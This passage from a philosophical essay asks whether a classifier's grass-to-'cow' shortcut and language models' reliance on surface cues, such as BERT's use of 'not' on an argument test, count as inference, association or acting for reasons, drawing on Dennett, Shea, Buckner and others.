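Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think Boghossian's standard for inference is too strict, because people also infer quickly and unconsciously. In one experiment they cite, people saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. Then p flashed for a twentieth of a second, between other images that kept them from consciously seeing it. This made q easier to process, but flashing q did not make p easier to process. One would expect a mere link between two ideas that had appeared together to work in both directions, whereas the inference is valid only from p to q.

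They call the basic kind of inference a bare inferential transition. A step from one mental state to another is of this kind if it meets three conditions:

1. Both states have a structure like that of a sentence.
2. The system has a built-in rule that covers the step because of how the two states are structured.
3. No other factor intervenes to produce the step.

The first condition requires states structured like sentences rather than pictures. "Bananas are often yellow" divides into words, and cutting it elsewhere leaves nonsense, whereas any piece of a picture of a banana still shows part of the scene. The second condition requires a rule that applies regardless of subject matter, such as the rule that leads from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the streets are wet" to "the streets are wet". The thinker doesn't have to represent the rule, which avoids Carroll's regress, and the rule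 doesn't have to be a good one. The third condition excludes cases like the overheating chip, in which the state for grass switched the answer to "cow" only by drawing too much power.

One of their examples resembles the classifier. It is a system that would go straight from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". This system follows a rule, but it doesn't infer, because its rule is specifically about rain and streets. To infer, it would need to represent "if it is raining, the streets are wet" as a separate premise, and then apply a general rule to that premise and "it is raining".

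The classifier's step from grass to "cow" looks like the built-in routine. For it to be an inference, the classifier would have to represent something like "if there is grass, there is probably a cow" and have general machinery for using such conditionals. An engineer could then remove the shortcut by deleting that conditional, and the machinery would still work for others, such as one linking sand to camels. A simple image classifier is unlikely to have either the conditional or the machinery. That doesn't automatically make the shortcut an association on this account, because a link that retraining couldn't weaken would be neither an inference nor an association.

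### A mapping or a common principle

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, draws a related distinction that doesn't require sentence-like structure. A basic network learns to answer "train" to one range of pictures and "cherry" to another. We can learn almost nothing about how it should treat the cherries from how it treats the trains. Such computation is, roughly, content-specific, because it maps particular inputs directly to particular outputs. Non-content-specific computation treats all inputs according to a common principle.

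Shea's distinction applies to the patterns of activity that a network uses to perform its task. One might object that a network treats all inputs alike, since it always multiplies them by numbers and adds up the results. Shea replies that this is true only at a lower level, just as the same physics governs everything the chip does.

The step from grass to "cow" is content-specific, but that doesn't make it defective. Shea thinks such direct mappings are a good model of what people do quickly and without deliberation, and that human thought combines them with steps that are not content-specific.

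A system that applies a common principle could also use a shortcut. Some systems store a record of every situation they encounter and classify a new one by averaging the most similar records, weighted by similarity. Suppose such a classifier received a picture of a tractor in a meadow. Its three closest records might be two cows in meadows, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, and an empty meadow, with a similarity of 0.4. The score for "cow" would then be (0.9 + 0.7) / (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4) = 0.8. The classifier applies the same principle to every picture, but its answer here is wrong because the grass makes the tractor picture similar to the cow pictures.

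Such a system can be corrected much more quickly. Adding one record of a tractor in a meadow, labelled "not a cow" and with a similarity of 1, displaces the empty meadow from the top three and lowers the score to 1.6 / 2.6, or about 0.62, without retraining.

### The lioness and the giraffe

Cameron Buckner, who proposed the category of artifacts discussed earlier, doubts that there is a sharp line between association and inference. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) summarises his 2019 account, on which the simplest inferences are flexible judgments of similarity. Lions, for example, normally leave giraffes alone because a kick can be deadly, but the lions of one reserve have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. A lioness there sees that the scene resembles earlier ones, and attacks. She uses no logical rule and needs no belief about evidence,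 but she doesn't respond to giraffes in a fixed way.

Her judgment can also go wrong. If the sand is slightly too thin to trap the giraffe and she can't see the difference, she gets kicked. Gottlieb and colleagues say that on Buckner's account this is still an inference, though a bad one.

The cow classifier does badly by this standard because it isn't flexible. It labels a meadow "cow" whether the meadow contains a cow, a tractor or nothing. But a network might learn to treat grass as a sign of cows when there is a fence, and not when there are goalposts. It would still rely on a spurious feature and could still miss a cow on a beach, but on Buckner's account it would be a better candidate for inference. A shortcut could then become an inference by becoming more sensitive to context, even if the network gained no rule or view about evidence.

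### An argument test that rewarded the word "not"

These accounts can be applied to an older experiment in which the task was to follow an argument. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced a test in which each item has a claim, a reason for it, and two other statements. One statement completes the argument, and the other would make the reason support the opposite claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right choice is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

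In early trials, a simple model of word sequences did no better than chance on the test items. Neural networks also learned nothing when reversed arguments were added to double the training set. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* presents these results as a sign that looking at the words alone would not be enough.

BERT, a language model from 2018, got 77% right in its best run, against about 80% for people without training in the task. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, doubted that it could know enough about search engines and monopolies to do so well. They found that across the collection, only one of the two statements contained "not" in 64% of the items, and that statement was the right one 61% of the time.

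"Not" by itself can't explain the score. The rule applied to 77% of the test items and was right on only 52% of those, so someone who followed it there and guessed on the rest would score about 52% (0.77 × 0.52 + 0.23 × 0.5). But there were many other cues, including words like "is" and "do" and pairs like "will not". Niven and Kao measured the cues' combined effect by removing parts of the argument, which left no argument to complete.

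| What BERT received | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and both statements | 77% | 71% |
| Both statements only | 71% | 68% |
| Reason and both statements | 75% | 57% |
| Claim and both statements | 73% | 50% |
| Everything, with the cues balanced | 53% | 51% |

BERT's best run scored 71% when it saw only the two statements, without the argument's reason or claim. Niven and Kao explain the six points between that and its best full score of 77% by adding the gains from the reason (four points) and the claim (two points). This sum uses only the best runs, which makes it less convincing than it looks. In the median run, adding only the reason or only the claim to the two statements lowered the score.

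The balanced test is much stronger evidence. For every item, Niven and Kao added a copy with the claim negated, so that the statement that had been wrong was now right. For example, if the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the argument needs the statement that all other search engines redirect to Google. Every cue in the two statements now appeared with the right answer as often as with the wrong one. BERT's accuracy fell to chance, but it should have stayed above chance if BERT had understood even some of the arguments. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That is a fair conclusion about a small model trained on 1,210 examples, but it doesn't show how much later models understand.

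On Boghossian's account, BERT didn't infer its choices, because nothing suggests that it took the word "not" to support anything. On Shea's, it had probably learned many mappings from particular wordings to particular choices. The verdict is less clear on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account. "Not" is one of the few words that a logical rule may mention, and their account allows bad rules, so a system that always accepted the sentence with a "not" in it might technically be following a bad logical rule. BERT's other cues, such as "do", count against this reading, since no rule of logic is about that word.

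Buckner's account is the most favourable to BERT. Niven and Kao found that, on the items that were easy for BERT, it relied on "not" less than two simpler models did. It had apparently learned when to ignore the word and use other cues, a little like the lioness who knows when to ignore the danger of a kick. But even if this was inference, it was about which statement looked right, and BERT could have inferred that from the usual wording of correct answers without reasoning about Google at all.

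### Conditioning or reasons

These accounts disagree about what inference is, so a test that doesn't depend on choosing between them would help. Gottlieb and colleagues propose one based on how a step can be changed. They developed it in reply to an argument that language models can't think because thinkers must be rational.

An incorrect inference is still an inference, as Gottlieb and colleagues point out. A teacher who finds one in a student's homework doesn't conclude that the student never inferred anything. So if the step from grass to "cow" is an inference, the classifier may have reasoned irrationally. But if it is an association, the step is arational, and it makes no more sense to criticise it than to criticise someone for thinking of pepper when they hear "salt".

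Psychologists know two standard ways to weaken an association. In extinction, one of the linked things keeps appearing without the other. A dog that salivates when a bell rings will gradually stop if the bell keeps ringing without food. Counterconditioning attaches an opposite value to the link, as when a dog gets a shock each time it tries to leave the yard.

Reasons don't affect associations the way they affect inferences. Suppose someone vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and later learns that the fish was fine but someone had added poison to it. The smell may still make them feel sick. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum contrast this with someone who discovers that bananas are really red and that all their experience of yellow ones was an elaborate prank. That person will stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana.

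Gottlieb and colleagues apply this contrast to language models. Their argument has two premises:

- If a step between mental states can be changed directly only by extinction or counterconditioning, and not by reasons, it is probably an association.
- The steps that language models make can be changed directly only by extinction or counterconditioning, and not by reasons.

They conclude that these steps are probably associations, *if* language models have mental states at all, which they don't try to prove.

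Gottlieb and colleagues defend the second premise by going through the ways of changing a model's behaviour, one of which is to continue its training. A model that had seen only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would always continue "sleep" with "furiously". If engineers then trained it on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, the habit would fade. They regard this as extinction.

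Another way is fine-tuning, in which people rate a model's answers and training adjusts it towards higher ratings. A model that tells users their questions are stupid will get low ratings until it stops. Gottlieb and colleagues see this as counterconditioning, with the rating serving as the shock. Engineers can also change settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. This affects every output, so Gottlieb and colleagues don't count it as changing any particular step directly. They compare it to putting electrodes in someone's brain, which could disrupt inferences and associations equally.

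The cow classifier fits this argument well. Engineers can weaken its link between grass and cows by training it on pictures of empty meadows and of cows at the beach, but nobody can give it a reason to stop relying on grass. If the classifier has mental states, the argument implies that its shortcut is an association.

But training can probably change any step a network makes. Even if a network had a built-in rule of logic, enough training on examples that violated the rule would presumably destroy it. So the success of retraining doesn't favour association over inference. Only the failure of reasons to change the step does, so the crucial test is whether talking to the model changes it.

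### Must a belief be stored in the weights?

Gottlieb and colleagues accept that a language model can learn within a conversation. If a prompt says that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. They grant that this doesn't look much like associative learning, but they deny that anything a model reads in a conversation can be its motivating reason.

A consideration can be someone's motivating reason only if they believe it. Beliefs are lasting states, which a language model would plausibly store in its weights, the adjustable numbers in its network. Those weights stay fixed while people chat with it. So a model that reads "Baltimore is not in Texas" gets a normative reason to stop treating Baltimore as the capital of Texas, but it can't come to believe what it has read and therefore can't respond to it as a reason.

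The argument's weak point is the claim that a new belief requires a change in the weights. If a cook tells a man with severe amnesia that a plate is hot, and the man fetches a cloth before picking it up, he does so because the plate is hot, even though he will forget the conversation within a minute. It would be odd to withhold judgment about his reason until a neurologist had checked whether any connections in his brain had changed.

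Gottlieb and colleagues count both passing judgments and lasting beliefs as thoughts, so they would have to explain why a passing judgment can't supply a reason. They could say that the amnesiac's brain stores the information briefly. But a language model also keeps what it has read available, in its activity and in the text of the conversation, and can use it in every later answer.

A network with fixed weights can still change its responses. Shea describes networks trained on many related problems, such as learning which pictures bring a reward. When the rewards change, these networks adapt through changes in their activity while their weights stay the same. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point against the argument that language models can't revise their beliefs.

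None of this shows that a model believes whatever is in its prompt. A model could repeat "Baltimore is not in Texas" on request and still plan a trip to Texas to see Baltimore. To find out whether it had acquired something like a belief, we would have to check whether the information affected its other answers in sensible ways, since we can't tell from the fact that its weights are frozen.

Gottlieb and colleagues consider a less demanding possibility, that a conversation provides reasons by directing the model's attention. They reply that attention is open to rational criticism only when the conclusion of an inference controls it. An employer who looks only at certain parts of a CV because of a prejudiced conclusion can be criticized as irrational, but someone who turns towards a gunshot can't. We would therefore need to know that the model infers before we could use its attention as evidence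 of inference.

Even so, their second premise is that *only* extinction and counterconditioning can change a model's steps, and they concede that chatting doesn't seem to be either. If chatting changes a step at all, rationally or not, the premise is false as stated. They might answer that chatting gives the model a new input and leaves the step alone, but giving someone a reason also gives them a new input.

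### Telling a model to ignore the grass

Suppose a model that handles both pictures and language calls a tractor in a meadow "cow". A tester then tells it that someone pasted the objects onto random backgrounds, and it answers "tractor". Nobody has retrained it or shown it any meadows without cows. The model's shortcut would have behaved more like the belief about yellow bananas than like the nausea, which usually persists after someone is told that the lutefisk was safe.

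Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, report a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacies unless the prompt explicitly told them to be critical. Floridi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models didn't check their own reasoning. The result also suggests that the prompt's wording alone could change which steps the models accepted.

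A successful instruction still wouldn't prove that the model had been inferring. Fine-tuning rewards models for doing as they are told, so the word "ignore" might suppress whatever comes after it, much as a trained dog drops a stick on command. A better experiment would give the model information without an order, and vary whether the information matters:

| What the tester says about the pictures | What a system that responds to reasons should do |
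|---|---|
| "The backgrounds are random." | Stop relying on grass |
| "The backgrounds are slightly blurred." | Change little, as long as the grass is still visible |
| "In this set, only the tractors stand on grass." | Treat grass as a sign of a tractor |
| "The backgrounds are random", from a source the model knows to be unreliable | Change less than it would for a reliable source |

A model that reacted the same way to all four sentences would probably be responding to any mention of backgrounds. If it sorted them correctly, and did the same for a cue it had never been warned about, it would be hard to describe as merely conditioned.

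The instruction might also leave the link intact and only override it. Someone who knows that the lutefisk was safe can force it down while still feeling sick. Similarly, the grass might still push the model towards "cow" while another process produces "tractor". To tell whether the link survived, researchers would have to look at the model's internal activity as well as its answers. If the push was still there, the original step was probably an association, although the corrected answer might involve some inference.

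The same experiment could give different results for different shortcuts in one model. A warning might remove the model's reliance on backgrounds but have no effect on its preference for the first of two options. We would then have no reason to expect one answer to cover all of the model's shortcuts.

### What an inference might be made of

Floridi and colleagues argue that language models produce text from learned associations and only appear to infer. A person who sees smoke infers that there is a fire because they know that fire causes smoke. A language model produces the word "fire" after "smoke" because the two words often occur together in its training text as cause and effect.

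Their position is closer to the opposing one than it sounds. They accept that a model asked for a possible cause of smoke will offer "fire" as a cause, and not just to complete a sentence. They also accept that choosing the next word is an inference in a purely statistical sense. They think the model lacks experience of the physical world and the ability to check an answer against it. These may matter for what a model's words mean, but it isn't clear that a model needs them to infer. Someone who has only read about volcanoes can still infer from reports of falling ash that one has erupted.

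In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) would drop the word "reasoning" for language models but keep "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample. Every model that makes a prediction infers in that sense, including the cow classifier, so this usage can't distinguish the depressive from someone who draws a conclusion.

Højer offers a useful way to measure how closely a model follows logic. If we reword a text without changing its logic, the probabilities of its possible continuations should hardly change. When there are two options, the change is the difference in the probability of either one, so a model that gives the right premise a probability of 0.8 in one wording and 0.6 in an equivalent wording has shifted by 0.2. A large shift suggests that the model relies on the wording. Højer thinks that even a very small shift would show only that the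 model had picked up stable regularities from its data. But if no result could count as evidence for reasoning, the measurements can't be evidence against it.

Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that, because a language model's initial training rewarded it for predicting words, predicting words is all it does. They call this the redescription fallacy. They mention models trained only on text in which every verb stood next to its subject. These models still chose the right verb form in new sentences where many words separated the two. In learning to predict words, they had learned more than links between neighbouring words.

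Gottlieb and colleagues accept that every neural network is associative in the trivial sense that it consists of weighted connections, and that this doesn't settle what kind of mental process the connections carry out. A network could in principle implement the rules that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe. On Buckner's view, inference and association are even more closely related, because an inference is a refined kind of association.

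Inferences may be built from associations, but that doesn't make every association an inference. The cow classifier links grass to "cow", and apparently nothing is built on that link. A language model may link "smoke" to "fire" and still answer "a fog machine" when the smoke is on a concert stage. Its link is then part of a larger process that can override it. To know whether the model inferred "fire" on some other occasion, we would have to know whether that process was at work then, or whether the model would have said "fire" even if someone had mentioned a concert.

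## What does the intentional stance say?

Representationalists and theorists of inference decide whether grass is the cow classifier's reason by looking inside it for a state with the right content or a step of the right kind. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) instead asked what we have to assume about a system to predict what it will do next. He thought that if we can predict its behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires, we need no further grounds for ascribing them to it, and its beliefs can then be its reasons.

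### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Someone playing chess against a computer could try to predict its moves by using the laws of physics to trace every electrical impulse through the machine. Dennett calls this the physical stance. It would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. In practice, people mostly take this stance when a computer fails, for example because it isn't plugged in.

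The player could also predict the machine's moves by assuming that it works as its designers intended and working through the instructions in its program. This is the design stance. People take it when they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way.

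A chess player's best hope of predicting a computer opponent's move is to work out the most sensible move, given the rules, the position and the aim of checkmate, and expect the computer to make it. This is called taking the intentional stance. We credit a system with the beliefs it ought to have, given what it has been able to find out, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs or purpose. Then we predict that it will do whatever would be rational given those beliefs and desires.

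Predictions from the intentional stance are riskier than those from the other stances. A design-stance prediction fails if a part breaks, while an intentional-stance prediction also fails if the design is poor.

Taking the intentional stance requires no claim about what happens inside the system. If a mouse can see a cat at the left hole and cheese at the right, we expect it to go for the cheese. We can credit the mouse with the belief that it should avoid a hole with a cat beside it, or with a rule that takes it straight from "cat on the left" to going right. Dennett points out that our predictions are the same either way. The difference between a stored premise and a built-in link, which is crucial on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account of inference, doesn't matter for predicting what the mouse will do.

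### Beliefs as patterns

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, made the stronger claim that anything whose behaviour is reliably and extensively predictable from the intentional stance really is a believer, not just something convenient to treat as one. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tried to explain what makes such a belief real. He thought a belief was a pattern in behaviour, with "pattern" defined as in the mathematics of data compression.

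Dennett's example is a set of pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. A pattern is real if some description of this kind is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it. As stray dots are added, the list of exceptions grows until this description is no shorter than listing every dot.

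We can apply this definition to the cow classifier, which answers "cow" when there is grass and "not a cow" when there is none. Its answers to the 2,000 training pictures take 2,000 bits to write out. Someone who has the pictures could instead use the rule "cow when there is a cow" and list the 200 exceptions, which are the 100 pictures of cows without grass and the 100 of grass without cows. Identifying 200 pictures out of 2,000 takes about 930 bits. The rule more than halves the length, so there is a real, though noisy, pattern of recognising cows. The rule "cow when there is grass" has no exceptions and takes almost no space.

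In a batch where grass is equally common with and without cows, the first rule is wrong half the time and saves nothing. In a batch of only cows on beaches and meadows without cows, the classifier's answers perfectly fit the rule "cow when there is *no* cow", but nobody would conclude that it was looking for the absence of cows. A pattern in one batch is weak evidence for a belief, so we want a pattern that still holds when the pictures change.

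Dennett also thinks that two real patterns can compete. Two people might have different accounts of what a woman called Ella believes and both make money betting on what she will do, with each winning some bets that the other loses. If neither can improve their account by studying their losses, he thinks there is no deeper fact about which account describes her real beliefs. The cow rule and the grass rule don't compete in this way, because the grass rule does at least as well on every batch and is just as easy to use.

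### Changing the belief or giving up on beliefs

Suppose a user assumes that the classifier looks for cows, then sees it label a tractor in a meadow "cow". According to Dennett, when a person surprises us, we first revise what we thought they knew or wanted, for example by supposing that they didn't hear the question or don't speak English. We question their rationality only if these revisions keep failing. In extreme cases, we stop treating them as rational and predict their behavior from what we have learned about how they respond, which is a kind of design stance.

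The user therefore has two options. One is to ascribe a different belief to the classifier, that grass means a cow. Given that belief, answering "cow" when shown a tractor in a meadow is sensible, and the grass is the classifier's reason. The other is to switch to the design stance and say that training strengthened a connection between grass and the label "cow". The grass is then a cause of the answer, and the user no longer credits the classifier with a reason.

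In another form of the first option, the user could change the desire and suppose that the classifier is looking for grass, which it calls "cow". On this reading, its answer to the tractor picture wasn't a mistake. No picture could settle which reading is right, because both predict the same answers. In a footnote, Dennett mentions two people who agree exactly on what a device will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He thinks the question of who is right has no answer.

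Dennett's discussion of thermostats suggests that both readings credit the classifier with too much. With different attachments, a thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so he would at most grant it the belief that something is too much of something, rather than the belief that the room is too cold. Similarly, an engineer could rename the classifier's output "pasture" without changing anything inside it, so it is hard to see what would make its belief a belief about cows.

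Dennett thinks the content of a system's beliefs becomes more definite as the system gains more ways to learn about the world and to act on what it learns. A thermostat that could see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December and order fuel from the cheapest dealer could not easily be used to control trains. Likewise, a classifier that could also recognise cows by their mooing and call a farmer when one got out would have a better claim to beliefs about cows.

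### What the belief adds

The table shows how often each of three descriptions of the classifier correctly predicts its answer, whether or not that answer is right.

| Pictures | "It looks for cows" | "It takes grass as a sign of cows" | "Its training linked grass to the label" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures like the training set | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Grass equally common with and without cows | 50% | 100% | 100% |
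| Only cows on beaches and meadows without cows | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The second description is much better than the first but never better than the third, because the belief it attributes to the model just restates the link between grass and the label.

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, makes a similar point about language models. If we treat a chatbot as wanting to predict the next word, we can predict its responses only by also crediting it with very detailed beliefs about which words follow which in each context. He thinks this would in effect be the design stance. Ascribing beliefs is useful when a few of them predict many responses, but "grass means cow" predicts only one kind of response.

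The design stance may even do better when the classifier does something unexpected, such as labelling an empty indoor football pitch "cow". An engineer who studies the training pictures may find that the label became linked to a green texture that plastic turf shares. Someone who wants to keep attributing the belief to the classifier has to attribute another, that plastic turf is grass. Each added belief is possible, but together they come to resemble an excuse in one of Dennett's examples, that a woman didn't believe the gun was loaded because she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil.

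Attributing a belief to Clever Hans does add to the explanation. A trained link between seeing the questioner's head jerk and stopping doesn't explain why he tore at his lines when blinders hid the questioner, so we would need a second link for that. One belief about how to get carrots, together with a desire for them, explains both behaviors.

A model that handles both pictures and language might be like Hans. If it labels a tractor in a meadow "cow" and we ascribe to it the belief that grass is a sign of cows, we should expect it to suggest searching the pastures for a lost cow. It should pick a car park when asked which picture is least likely to show a cow, and it should stop labelling meadows "cow" after being told that all the cows are indoors for the winter. The link between grass and the label predicts none of this. If all of it happened, the one belief would explain what would otherwise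 take several separate links, and it would be useful to say that grass was the model's reason. If the model still labelled meadows "cow" after hearing about the winter, we would have to explain that answer from the design stance, even if its answers about pastures fitted the belief.

### Can a pattern be deviant?

Whether reasoning is deviant depends on how a reason leads to an answer, which the intentional stance doesn't describe. If we observe Davidson's climber only once, his behaviour fits the pattern of acting for a reason, because he believes that loosening his grip will get him what he wants.

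Deep theories treat beliefs and desires as internal states, and count an action as intentional if those states cause it in the right way. Frankish calls Dennett's theory shallow, because it counts an action as intentional if it fits a pattern we can predict by attributing beliefs and desires. The shallow theorist seems unable to say what went wrong when Davidson's climber, unnerved by his own wish to be rid of the man on his rope, loosens his hold.

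We may have to look at what the climber and the juror would do in other situations to see that their behaviour departs from what their reasons support. If fright loosened the climber's grip, equal fright would also have made him drop a man he was desperate to save. Likewise, the angry juror would have voted guilty after anything that made her just as furious.

Dennett insists that patterns of this sort are causal. He imagines "Free Lunch" signs in restaurant windows in New York and Tokyo. The size of the crowd each sign draws depends much more on what it means to passers-by than on its colour or lettering. We could similarly ask whether the juror's vote varies with what the evidence supports or with how infuriating the evidence is.

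The beam model, whose last stage responds only to the hedging in an internal draft, is a harder case. If clients who ask politely get more hedging, politeness will sometimes change the verdict, and a tester could discover this without examining the model's internals. But if the hedging depends only on the calculated result, no input will reveal that the last stage is responding to the hedging rather than the result. Anyone who takes the intentional stance will then conclude that the model answers "unsafe" because the beam is too thin. This matches the earlier conclusion that such hedging would be a code and not a deviation.

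The stance therefore allows for deviance, but only if the wrong route affects behaviour in some situation. It would not capture a one-off event that nothing in the system made likely to recur. Davidson's climber may have had an accident of this kind.

### Must a thinker be rational?

If ascribing beliefs means assuming rationality, a system that is irrational enough might not have any beliefs. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue along these lines:

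- If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence.
- Thinkers are by their nature rational.
- So ChatGPT does not think.

As Gottlieb and colleagues report, Stoljar and Zhang count a thinker as rational if most of its inferences are correct, meaning that the premises entail or support the conclusion. People can therefore be rational despite their well-known lapses. Stoljar and Zhang suspect that ChatGPT fails this test because its premises would be about which words tend to follow which, and such premises don't support conclusions about the world. To defend the premise that thinkers are rational, they ask us to imagine something that never responds correctly to its evidence. They think we should conclude that it isn't a thinker, rather than that it is an extremely irrational one.

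Gottlieb and colleagues reply, as with the student's homework, that an incorrect inference is still an inference. They contrast "incorrect inference" with "kosher bacon", which isn't bacon, and compare it to seeing a straight stick as bent, which is still seeing. They argue that something irrational makes incorrect inferences and that anything that makes inferences thinks, so irrationality would show that ChatGPT *does* think.

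This is convincing about any single inference but less so about all of them together. A chess player can play a whole game of bad moves, but if someone never makes a legal move, we would say that they aren't playing chess. Stoljar and Zhang could likewise accept that every incorrect inference is an inference and still deny that something that makes no correct inferences is inferring at all.

Dennett would agree with them on this. If we can't assume that a system believes roughly what follows from its other beliefs, we can't rule out its doing something completely stupid, so ascribing beliefs to it predicts nothing. But his standard is easier to meet than it sounds. Dennett points out that even if the ancient philosopher Democritus's physics was entirely false, he still had countless true beliefs about things like which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals. By this standard,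 a language model would have to be wrong about nearly everything before its mistakes counted against its having beliefs.

It is also doubtful that a language model's premises are only about words. When Frankish asked ChatGPT about the novelist Balzac, it answered that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, that he was not in Rome on his wedding day, and that a fan who wanted to see where he got married should go to Berdychiv. (In another trial, it put the wedding in Paris.) We could explain these answers by a belief about Balzac, or by a belief that the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good one to use. Stoljar and Zhang need a fact that favours the second explanation, but Frankish suspects that both predict the same answers, which on a shallow theory would make them two ways of saying the same thing.

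Their standard gives odd results for the cow classifier. In the training pictures, grass makes a cow 90% likely, so the step from grass to "cow" is usually correct in their sense, but it is never correct where all the cows are on beaches. If we judged the classifier by its success in each place, it might count as thinking in the first and not in the second, even though nothing inside it had changed. Whether something thinks presumably doesn't depend on where its pictures were taken.

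### When to give up on reasons

Even if irrationality doesn't prevent a system from thinking, we may explain a particular answer better without mentioning reasons. An anthropologist who sees people pour the first of their beer on the ground may think it wasteful until someone explains that it is for their ancestors. But if a man spills beer because his hand shakes, a belief about ancestors doesn't explain the spill.

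Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, think that language models pose a similar puzzle because they are impressive but also behave strangely. They recommend the pragmatic, pluralist approaches that social scientists developed for interpreting other cultures. We can then judge case by case whether a strange behaviour makes sense after all, is irrational, or is better explained in non-rational terms. A model could have reasons for most of what it tells us about farming but none for labelling a tractor "cow".

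This flexibility becomes a problem if we credit a model with reasons whenever its answers are good and blame its training whenever they are bad, because nothing the model does could then count against our view of it. To avoid this, we should explain a right answer and a wrong one in the same way if the same feature produced both. The classifier answers "cow" to both a cow in a meadow and a tractor in a meadow because of the meadow, so we should credit it with the same reason in both cases or with no reason in either.

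### Which failures count

Researchers often infer from a model's failures that it lacks some ability. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine this inference in *Deflating Deflationism*. They imagine a student who does well on arithmetic tests set by their tutor but no better than chance on tests set by anyone else. The tutor begins to suspect that the student is cheating or has memorised answers to recurring questions. Similarly, if a language model succeeds at a task but fails when someone changes a few irrelevant details, its success may not be best explained by an ability to do the task.

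But a failure can have other causes. In 2024, language models had notorious trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues explain that a language model receives words in chunks, which for this word may be "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than letter by letter. They think the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

People are also brittle on some questions. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues note that early or smaller language models often did the same, apparently by matching the question to a familiar pattern. We don't conclude from such mistakes that people can't understand questions.

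Failures of this kind also go out of date quickly. A model that got the Ark question wrong in 2023 could still give the coherent run of answers about Balzac's wedding that Frankish published in 2024. The strongest models of late 2026 can handle far harder problems than either, but they may still take shortcuts. A system can do most things very well and still settle some answers by a feature irrelevant to the question, so we can't tell from its best or worst performance how it reached an answer in between.

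A base model has only learned to continue text, without further training as an assistant, so it may be unclear whether a wrong output is a wrong answer. Given an exam question, it may continue with a mistake because students' scripts are full of them, and that could be a very good continuation. Calling it a failure of reasoning assumes that the model was trying to answer the question. The user who wondered whether the classifier was looking for cows or for grass had the same problem, because we can't say that a system has made a mistake until we have decided what it was trying to do.

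If the cow classifier could recognise cows and backgrounds only interfered with that ability, it should easily recognise a cow on a blank background. Instead, it outputs "not a cow". This failure shows that it lacks the ability its designers wanted, but leaves open whether it has another kind of reason.

### Behaviour across contexts

The questions and answers about Balzac Frankish published all came from one conversation. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that we need to observe a model in many different situations to find out what, if anything, it believes. They also think looking inside the model can't replace these observations.

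They borrow an example from the study of weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Researchers had long tested these fish with signals that covered the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals were mainly communication, and that prey affected just a small part of the field. When they then tested the fish with signals that covered only a small area, they discovered a filtering mechanism in the nerves that the earlier experiments had missed.

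Distinguishing between believing something and merely accepting it requires several contexts. A builder may be fairly sure that a plank will hold, but treat it as unsafe because a fall would be fatal. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to the next, whereas what someone accepts also depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that the usual probes of a model's internal activity can tell the two apart, because both affect what a model does and both can occur across many subjects.

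A shortcut raises the same question. A model might rely on grass only when someone wants a quick label, and look for the animal when told that a farmer will be fined for every mistake. It would be misleading to say that this model believes grass means cows, but someone who tested it only with quick labels would not discover that it sometimes looks for the animal. Friedman and Duede suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it still has.

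They also leave open whether models have beliefs at all, since they think many practical questions can be answered without settling this. That seems right for predicting when a shortcut will cause trouble. But varying the context helps us decide whether the model has a reason only if we already know which patterns of behaviour count as having one.

Friedman and Duede report that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who defend the view that language models have minds, adopt a holistic account of desire, on which a system desires something if it has enough of a list of typical features. These include tending to do what it believes will bring the thing about, taking pleasure in the prospect, believing that the thing is good, attending to reasons for having it, noticing information that bears on it, and tending to desire what is good and what it needs to survive.

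The classifier does badly by this standard. Information about grass captures its attention, at a stretch, but it does nothing to bring about cows or grass and has no attitude to either. A language model that can plan a search for a lost cow, give reasons for searching and change its plan when one fails has several more of the features. Holism also explains why one shortcut needn't matter much. If a model has most of what goes with wanting to answer correctly, one answer settled by a background doesn't show that it lacks the desire, just as one careless answer doesn't show that a student lacks it.

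Cappelen and Dever's standard shows that we shouldn't decide by one feature, but it leaves "enough" vague, and its list of features was made for animals and people. A language model may have many of the features that involve language and none that involve pleasure or survival.

### Lecterns and lookup tables

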